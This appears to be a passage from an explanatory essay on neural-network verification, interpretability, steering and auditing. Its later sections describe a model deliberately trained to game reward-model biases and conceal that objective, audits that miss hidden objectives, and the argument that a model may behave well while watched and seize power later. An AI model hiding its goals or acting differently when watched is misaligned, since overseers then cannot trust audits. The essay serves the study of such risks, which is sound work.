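The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues therefore settled most of their questions despite the worst case, but the five timeouts show that it can still matter in practice. They used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they do not claim that the results are guaranteed to be sound.

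*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends this approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Language models, however, have far more than 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues did not need to understand what any neuron was for, but interpretability researchers hope that knowing what the parts do can make prediction easier.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known mechanism that people have worked out almost completely is the one a small network uses for clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 positions (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*).

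On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does something similar on five clocks at once. On clock k, each step forward turns the hand by w = k × 360/113 degrees.

1. The network converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, wa and wb.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using rules such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
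3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from the five clocks, for which k is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one clock, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On clock 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps bring the hand almost back to where it started. If all five clocks count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, while the right one totals 5.

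This description accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, predictions became much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the prediction loss by 70 per cent.

The network was trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Someone who knows its method can predict that it will add the remaining pairs correctly, and it nearly always does. But a computer can run the network on every pair in moments, so nobody needs to know the method to find this out.

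The more impressive prediction concerns training. The network first memorised its examples and did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got those right too. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with the five frequencies alone, and could see the general method forming well before the test scores improved. The activations therefore contained evidence about untested inputs before the test scores did. However, the researchers had identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

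A description of how one network does modular addition may not apply to the next network trained on it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings produced different circuits for the task, and proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks arrive at the frequencies they use, starting from random weights. If theories like these held for larger models, inspectors could reuse some of their work after each retraining, but so far the theories cover only networks that do modular addition.

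### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A good explanation of a model should reduce how much testing the model needs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this reduction in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

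The models work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If a list contains 31, 30 and two much smaller numbers, the 31 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 30 gets most of the rest.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Wherever the explanation left something out, they had to assume that the missing part reduced accuracy as much as possible.

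| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's attention, copying and direct paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends on size | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the terms | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed that a model must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking the simpler lists takes about four million times less calculation than running the model on every list, and it covers lists that nobody has tested.

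This is prediction in a strict sense, and it can be used to grade explanations, because among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a model's mechanism. Wilson Wu and colleagues' guarantees for networks trained on group operations are part of the same line of work.

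A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy still allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, and it does not identify which inputs produce them. That might be acceptable for arithmetic homework, but not if one of those inputs made a model help with an attack, because attackers can search for that input.

The main obstacle is that unexplained errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 components each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the total error will usually be around 1 and the answer will almost always be right. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues had this problem with a single layer. When they approximated each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude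 larger than the real one.

They speculate that there may often be no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest, among other things, replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. This could make larger models manageable, but the estimates would be less useful than proofs against someone who deliberately looks for atypical inputs.

### Predicting mistakes in a language model

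Proofs like these are far from feasible for language models, but a partial understanding can still help. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after a distribution shift. They created this shift by changing details that should not matter, such as the language of the names in a question.

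Their best method is called counterfactual simulation. In the Mary and John task, the model has to work out whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues first found the activations that hold this position. To judge the model's answer to a new sentence, they then followed these steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence, and save those activations.
2. Run it on several familiar sentences that it answers correctly, but insert the saved activations.
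3. See whether the outputs change as they should. If the model answered the new sentence with the first name, it should now give the first name in each familiar sentence as well.

If this works every time, the model is probably using its usual method on the new sentence, and its answer is probably right. They compared this with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes, which read activations chosen without regard to what the model uses. The last three columns give AUROCs, with the best result for each type of method:

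| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Currency format changed | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
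| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts tested and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest after a shift. On price questions in the familiar format, an ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91.

This supports the argument that a monitor should read the activations the model uses. But finding those activations was not enough, because the score of a probe trained on the ones the model uses for price questions also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.69. Testing whether those activations still served the same function held up much better.

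The method must run the model on the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot list problem inputs in advance. It also requires some prior idea of how the model does the task. For the multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues knew little beyond the shared format, and their method had only a small advantage. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct, which is easier to define than whether it would be safe.

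### Simplified models that stop matching

A description of a model can also fail in the cases where people need it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the part of the model that determines where attention goes, as researchers often do before interpreting it. One simplification kept only the few directions in which the activations varied most.

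With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, so someone who tested it only on those would have thought it an excellent description. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost the finer detail that the original needed for harder cases.

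*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a smaller example, in which a network could still identify an easy feature perfectly when only the two directions with the most variation were kept, but did no better than chance on a harder feature until at least four were kept. The directions with the most variation are the easiest to notice, but they may not be the ones that matter on a new input.

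A second simplification erred the other way. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model slightly more often. An inspector who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated the original's reliability, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

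They found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. In the worst case, simplifying one attention head left 75 per cent of predictions unchanged for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages the model had not seen. The gap does not appear with every shift, as there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The models were still small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They think simplifying a whole circuit at once might widen the gap.

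Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that building the simplification from more varied inputs might help, but nobody can collect examples of a situation they have not thought of. Huang and colleagues' approach is more promising here. They also began with a description based on familiar inputs, but they checked whether it still applied to each new input. A developer who cannot prove that a description will always hold can at least use such a check to detect when it doesn't.

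### Why software proofs go further

Ordinary programs also have far more possible inputs than anyone can test, but programmers can sometimes prove how a program will behave on all of them. Such a guarantee needs the code, a precise specification of what it should do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Readable code alone is not enough. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the fact that most software is full of bugs, even though people wrote it and can read it.

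For the network with the threshold, a specification might be "for every x from 0 to 200, y is at least 0". An attempt to prove this would fail, because y is −8 when x is 112, the first whole number that breaks the rule. Without the specification, the formula alone would not show that this is a fault, because the designer might have wanted a negative output.

Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that link its specification to its C code, and the C code to the binary that the processor runs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

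In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the compact proofs, were among the researchers. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, or tests it by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

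OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements that served as the specification. Claude then proved these statements for every input up to 64 megabytes. While doing so, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

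A 64-megabyte input has about 512 million bits, so there are far more possible inputs than on/off patterns in a network with 300 neurons. The proofs are possible because programs have structure that a prover can use. Suppose a program reads a file one character at a time and stops at the end. If it starts within the file and no step can take it past the end, it stays within the file however long the file is, so one argument covers every input. Programmers usually write code with such facts in mind, but nobody deliberately puts them into a network during training. Researchers have to look for them, as Gross and colleagues did with the attention that grows with size.

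The guarantees are strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says they cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, within a model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantees don't cover whether the output is correct, so a library that returned a blank page for every document could pass. To prove that a program does its job, someone must first specify what it should do. A public standard already does this for zlib, a compression program in the Linux kernel, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the program conforms to it.

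### A specification for safe behaviour

Nobody has a comparable standard for a chatbot. Gross and colleagues note that their kind of theorem can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". "The largest of four numbers" is easy to specify, but whether a chatbot meets the standard "does not help anyone commit a serious crime" depends on what the words mean, who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave this incompleteness in the specification as the reason for wanting interpretability.

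Writing the rule down can be hard even when the subject is geometry. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst option when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Using Reluplex, they found that this rule was false for 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue a turn after the danger has passed. It took human judgement to recognise that this behaviour was acceptable and the specification was wrong.

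One way around the difficulty is to use a second model to define safety. Developers could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers, then try to prove that the chatbot never gives an answer the classifier would flag. But if the classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful answers, the chatbot could give any of those without breaking the rule. Even with a valid proof, developers would still have to test the classifier to find out how accurate it was.

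Another option is to specify only narrow, precise rules, such as "the model never outputs this password" or "small changes to this input never change the advice". Reluplex could prove the second rule for particular inputs to one of the aircraft networks. These rules are useful, but even a long list of them may omit the case that causes harm. For example, the pneumonia model could have met a rule that its risk estimates match the records and still have led to asthma patients being sent home.

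For AI agents, some of the most useful specifications may concern the ordinary software around the model. "The agent cannot change files outside this folder" is a statement about permissions, and seL4's developers have proved statements of roughly this kind about access control. If the surrounding software enforces the rule correctly, nobody has to predict what the model will try to do, because the rule holds regardless. It does not prevent harm that the agent can do inside the folder or by sending a persuasive message to the person who set its permissions.

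## Testing the description by changing the model

If a description correctly names the cause of a behaviour, changing that cause should change the behaviour in the predicted way and change little else. Researchers test this by adding a chosen direction to the activations (steering), setting individual features to new values, or editing the weights. These changes also have a practical purpose, since a developer who has found the cause of a dangerous mistake will want to correct it.

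### What to measure

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a change to its activations corrects 30 of the 100 errors. If the change also makes 5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, it adds 45 new errors, and the model now makes 115 errors instead of 100. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of errors a change corrects and the share of correct answers it makes wrong. The same applies when developers steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested.

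Both figures need to be compared with the results of a random change of the same size, like the random directions that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT. They also need to be compared with a plain baseline, such as asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt, which shows whether the developer needed the description at all. If changes based on the description work better than random ones but worse than a prompt, the description may well be true, but it isn't yet much use for controlling the model.

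### Missed hazards in patients' messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct the mistakes two language models made in medical triage. They gave the models 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. A physician had written half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. A program counted a hazard as caught if the model's answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

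Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 per cent. Steerling-8B, which routes its calculation through 33,732 named concepts that users can turn up or down, caught 51. Yet linear probes on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model knew much more than it acted on, and tried four methods of closing the gap:

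1. In Steerling-8B, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 of these to their average values in cases the model had caught.
3. They used the logit lens, which turns each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, to look for words such as "ambulance". These never came near the top. They then took the average difference between the activations for caught and missed hazards, and added this direction at layer 22.
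4. They did almost the same at layer 23, where the probe had worked best, and called the direction a truthfulness separator vector.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: caught-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
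| Qwen: caught-minus-missed direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the physician-written cases. Oddly, turning the hazard concepts off worked better than fixing them at any other value tested, but no better than turning off random concepts.

In the best result, shown in the fifth row, Qwen detects 80 of the 144 hazards, up from 65. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could try a random direction at strength 10, but at strength 5 their direction clearly beat a random one. However, they computed their direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do less well on new ones.

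The table also leaves out the benign cases. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 of them, and the published results don't include how many of these became false alarms under steering. A change that made the model classify every case as an emergency would correct all 79 missed hazards and lose none of the 65 it had already caught, so the figures for hazards alone can't show that steering improved the model's judgement. There is also no prompting baseline for Qwen, because the researchers tried a more safety-minded prompt only on Steerling-8B.

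They suggest that the autoencoder counts were zero because later layers make up for a change in one layer. But the count was also zero when they doubled the strength of the edit and when they used random features. Such a uniform result could mean the edit never took effect, which they could check by looking at the activations in the next layer. The autoencoder was also weak. It learned from only 62,662 sets of activations, all from the 400 cases, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once.

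### What the gap of 53 points compares

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, calculated by subtracting 45.1 from 98.2. But the two numbers measure different things. The 98.2 is the probe's AUROC, which describes how well it ranks cases, and the 45.1 is the percentage of hazards that the model caught. These measures can differ widely even for the same system, since one that flags every case catches 100 per cent of hazards but has an AUROC of 0.5.

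A fairer comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the model. Treating Qwen's yes-or-no verdicts as scores, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of about 0.65, which is 33 points below the probe's. Qwen's AUROC here is the average of the share of hazards it caught (45.1 per cent) and the share of benign cases it cleared (84.4 per cent). The gap in accuracy is 26 points, with the probe right in about 96 per cent of cases and the model in 70 per cent.

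Some of what remains comes from the program that read the answers. It missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version counted 105 hazards as caught by Qwen instead of 65, so Qwen had caught about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed. The direction used for steering, which separates caught from missed hazards, may therefore partly separate two ways of wording the same advice, and some of the 19 corrections from steering may be changes of wording. The researchers reply that the program treated steered and unsteered answers alike, which is true but doesn't remove this problem.

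The probe's score is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so the words in a message may be enough to identify the hazard. Hazards and benign cases were also split unevenly between the two halves of the data. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the half made up of real messages contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A detector that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

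The gap may still be real, since Qwen missed 39 hazards even by the refined count. But the study is stronger evidence that these correction attempts had little effect than that the model understood the danger and failed to act on it.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers had found a similar gap between locating and changing something in a simpler setting. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, a kind of activation patching:

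1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, those layers have restored 54 per cent of it.

They then used an editing method called ROME to replace facts with false ones, for instance to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit in three ways. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.97 scores 0.97. The paraphrase score does the same for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures whether the edit also moved other Spanish institutions to Sweden.

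Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing found the fact, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing results and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with several editing methods, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

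Suppose a number passes through three layers, and the second adds 4 to it. Subtracting 4 at any of the three layers cancels the addition, so a successful edit doesn't show which layer added the 4. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer of GPT-J may similarly override information that builds up at other layers.

They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since it may correctly show where the model carries a fact even if that isn't the best place to change it. Their result is a bigger problem for the many studies that confirmed a location by editing there. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, so a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was.

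### Prompting against steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering a model on a common benchmark. Each method has to make the model include a concept, such as baseball, while following an ordinary instruction, such as "write a poem". A second language model scores the result 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a page that only repeats "baseball" scores zero.

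| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for the purpose | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction found by a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin. The bottom row is more informative about descriptions, because the same probes detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.940. A direction that is excellent for recognising baseball can therefore be nearly useless for making the model write about it.

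The autoencoder result has since improved. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features' labels, written by language models, were poor. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others got that label. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

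With these changes, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still trailed prompting. Removing the step that picked out features with a strong effect on the model's output made little difference. Most labels chosen purely by correlation described both when a feature is active and what it does. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best matches from each site, so they showed that good features exist but did not establish whether a typical label is reliable.

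They also consider prompting an unfair comparison, because developers train models to follow prompts. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to test whether a feature's label is true, but a developer who only wants to change the model's behaviour has no reason to care why prompting works better.

### Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They held back some jailbreaks for a final test under distribution shift. They expected a probe using only a few autoencoder features to do well on this test because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

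An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature fitted even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fitted them but did worse than the ordinary probe on the final test. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions scored up to 0.048 lower on the final test than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoders had also lost relevant information.

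The team didn't alter the model, so their results don't show whether any feature has a causal effect. But the results are evidence about whether the dictionary contains the concept an inspector would want to alter. The team offered several explanations, including that the autoencoders had missed the concept and that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model at all. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have performed better, because a classifier built from a few clear concepts won't necessarily handle new inputs better. Neel Nanda, one of the team, replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but that one this large suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

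*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence that sparse autoencoders can miss concepts. In tests on artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

The DeepMind team did find the features useful for checking data. One feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results from simpler methods. Marks cites a success from his own work, in which he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting the features they judged to be about gender, but deleting gendered words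 from the text later turned out to work well too. He still thinks deleting features could help where nobody has labelled data that isolate the unwanted concept.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) advises researchers to start with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and to design new ones only if those fail.

### A wrong description or a crude tool

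When a change to the model doesn't have the predicted effect, the description may be wrong, or it may be right but the tool used to change the model may be too crude to make the intended change.

There is evidence that these tests can fail both because the description is wrong and because of how the model is changed. In the triage study, the caught-minus-missed direction at layer 23 gained nothing at strength 1 (5 hazards corrected, 5 lost) and 15 hazards at strength 10, so the same description looked useless or moderately good depending on the strength. The benchmark results point more towards wrong descriptions. ReFT-r1 and the probe both supply a single direction to add, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 and the probe 0.098, so adding a direction can evidently work much better than it did with the probe's. Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels, the selection of features and the strengths together,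 so their improvement supports both explanations.

Researchers can separate the two readings by keeping the tool fixed and changing only the direction. For triage, they could write pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as a patient on blood thinners asking about taking aspirin in one and about a saline nose spray in the other. They would use some of the pairs to train a direction at a chosen layer that makes the model flag the first kind of message and clear the second. They would then use the remaining pairs to compare the trained direction with the one named in the description and with a random one, all at the same layer and range of strengths.

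| Trained direction | Described direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works about as well | The description has passed a real test |
| Works | No better than random | The tool is good enough, so the description is probably wrong about the cause |
| Fails | Fails | The tool or the layer is inadequate, so the description hasn't had a fair test |

The harmless message in each pair shows whether a direction just makes the model more alarmed about everything. In the last case, researchers could next plant the cause in a model themselves and try the tool on that model. If the tool fails there too, it is at fault.

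The triage study can't distinguish the second row from the third, because it had no trained direction. It also didn't quite test its own description, which was that Qwen recognises hazards along the direction the probe found. The researchers instead steered along the difference between caught and missed hazards, which lies at about 60 degrees to the direction separating hazardous from benign cases.

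### When the change works

When changing a model has the effect a description predicts, the result supports the description, but it tests only what the description says about the part the researchers changed. Suppose a model's tendency to deceive users is 3a + 2b, where a and b are activations that both equal 1, and a description mentions only a. It predicts that setting a to zero will lower the total by 3, and the total does fall from 5 to 2. But the model still deceives users because of b, which the description omits.

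A change can also succeed when the description is wrong about the cause, as with the edits to GPT-J that worked at almost any layer. Trying the same change in places where, according to the description, it shouldn't work helps to rule this out. To find something like b, researchers have to investigate what produces the behaviour that remains after the change.

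## Judging a claim that nothing harmful was found

An auditor who finds something wrong with a model can usually confirm it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that used interpretability tools on a model with planted flaws and suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water. That answer was evidence of the flaw whether or not the tools were reliable.

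An auditor who finds nothing harmful has no comparable way to check that result. The model may be harmless, but a harmful mechanism may also lie in a part that nobody examined, have been mistaken for a harmless one, or have stayed inactive on the prompts the auditor used. If the auditor ablated the mechanism, a backup component may have taken over and hidden the effect. Showing that no input triggers harmful behaviour is hard in the worst case, and under cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are infeasible to find even with full access to the weights.

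An audit may also find no harmful plan because the model hasn't formed one yet. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique of the field's hopes, quotes Evan Hubinger's argument that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may behave well because it reasons that this is a good way to gain influence while somebody is watching. An auditor could correctly report that the model contains no plan to seize power, and the model might still seize it when it got the chance.

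### Stating what the search covered

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose that 5 per cent of models of this kind have a hidden objective, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team recognises every harmful mechanism it examines. The team would catch only 30 per cent of hidden objectives, so finding nothing would lower the chance that the model has one from 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. If the team recognised only half of the harmful mechanisms it examined, the chance would fall only to about 4.3 per cent.

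Auditors usually examine the components that seem most relevant rather than a random sample, which helps if they are good at judging relevance. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that checks the 1,000 autoencoder features most closely related to malicious behaviour. The team finds that none of them contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless descriptions, which the team did not check, can also contribute to deception.

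Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is harmful. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects that features are not good or bad in themselves. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a dangerous weapon. Harm may come from the way many ordinary features work together, and a list of features may not show this, just as a list of the atoms in a substance doesn't show whether it is poisonous.

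Some auditors examine a readable substitute for the model, such as an autoencoder, which may not work the way the model does. Barez and colleagues write that if auditors find no deception circuit in the substitute, they can conclude only that the substitute doesn't seem to have one.

Their advice is to state how much of the model the search covered, which tools the auditors used and what those tools are known to miss. They would accept the claim that "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", but not the claim that no deception circuit exists. (An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to the output.) A fuller pair of invented examples might read:

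- Badly worded: "We inspected the model's internals and confirmed that it is not deceptive."
- Well worded: "We searched for mechanisms that make the model mislead users about its goals. We examined the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest attribution scores on 2,000 English prompts, and no attention heads. In trials, this procedure found 12 of 20 planted objectives and raised a false alarm on 1 of 20 harmless models. It found nothing in this model."

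The well-worded version includes the trial results, which readers need in order to judge how much the search should change their minds.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose again that 5 per cent of models have a hidden objective. As in the invented trials, an audit catches 60 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

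| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| No hidden objective | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All models | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,225 models with a clean result, 200 (about 2.2 per cent) have a hidden objective. A clean result therefore cuts the chance of a hidden objective by a little more than half. An alarm has a much larger effect, raising the chance from 5 to 39 per cent, and investigators can then look for proof.

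If real hidden objectives are harder to find than planted ones, and the audit catches only 20 per cent of them, it will miss 400 of the 500. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden objective only to about 4.2 per cent. The auditors would have done the same work and written the same report in both cases.

The calculation works for any figures:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of hidden objectives missed ÷ share of harmless models cleared)

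With a catch rate of 60 per cent, this gives odds of 5/95 × 0.40/0.95, or about 0.022. Nobody knows the true starting odds. If 20 per cent of models had hidden objectives, the same clean result would leave a 9.5 per cent chance that the model had one.

The catch rate is uncertain too. An audit that found 12 of 20 planted objectives might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The chance that a model has a hidden objective despite a clean result is then between about 1.0 and 3.4 per cent, even if real objectives are no harder to find than planted ones.

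A single audit would need a catch rate of about 98.2 per cent to reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit's catch rate was at least this high, researchers would have to try it on about 165 models with planted objectives and miss none.

### Searches for planted objectives

The best-known trial is by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, and appears to be the exercise with red and blue teams that Amodei cited. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

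Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had training data. Researchers sometimes got the model to reveal the objective without any white-box method, by making it write the user's next message instead of its own. Marks told VentureBeat that if expert auditors search a model for hidden goals and find none, "that will provide some assurance".

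AI agents later replayed the same game, and a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to finding the objective.

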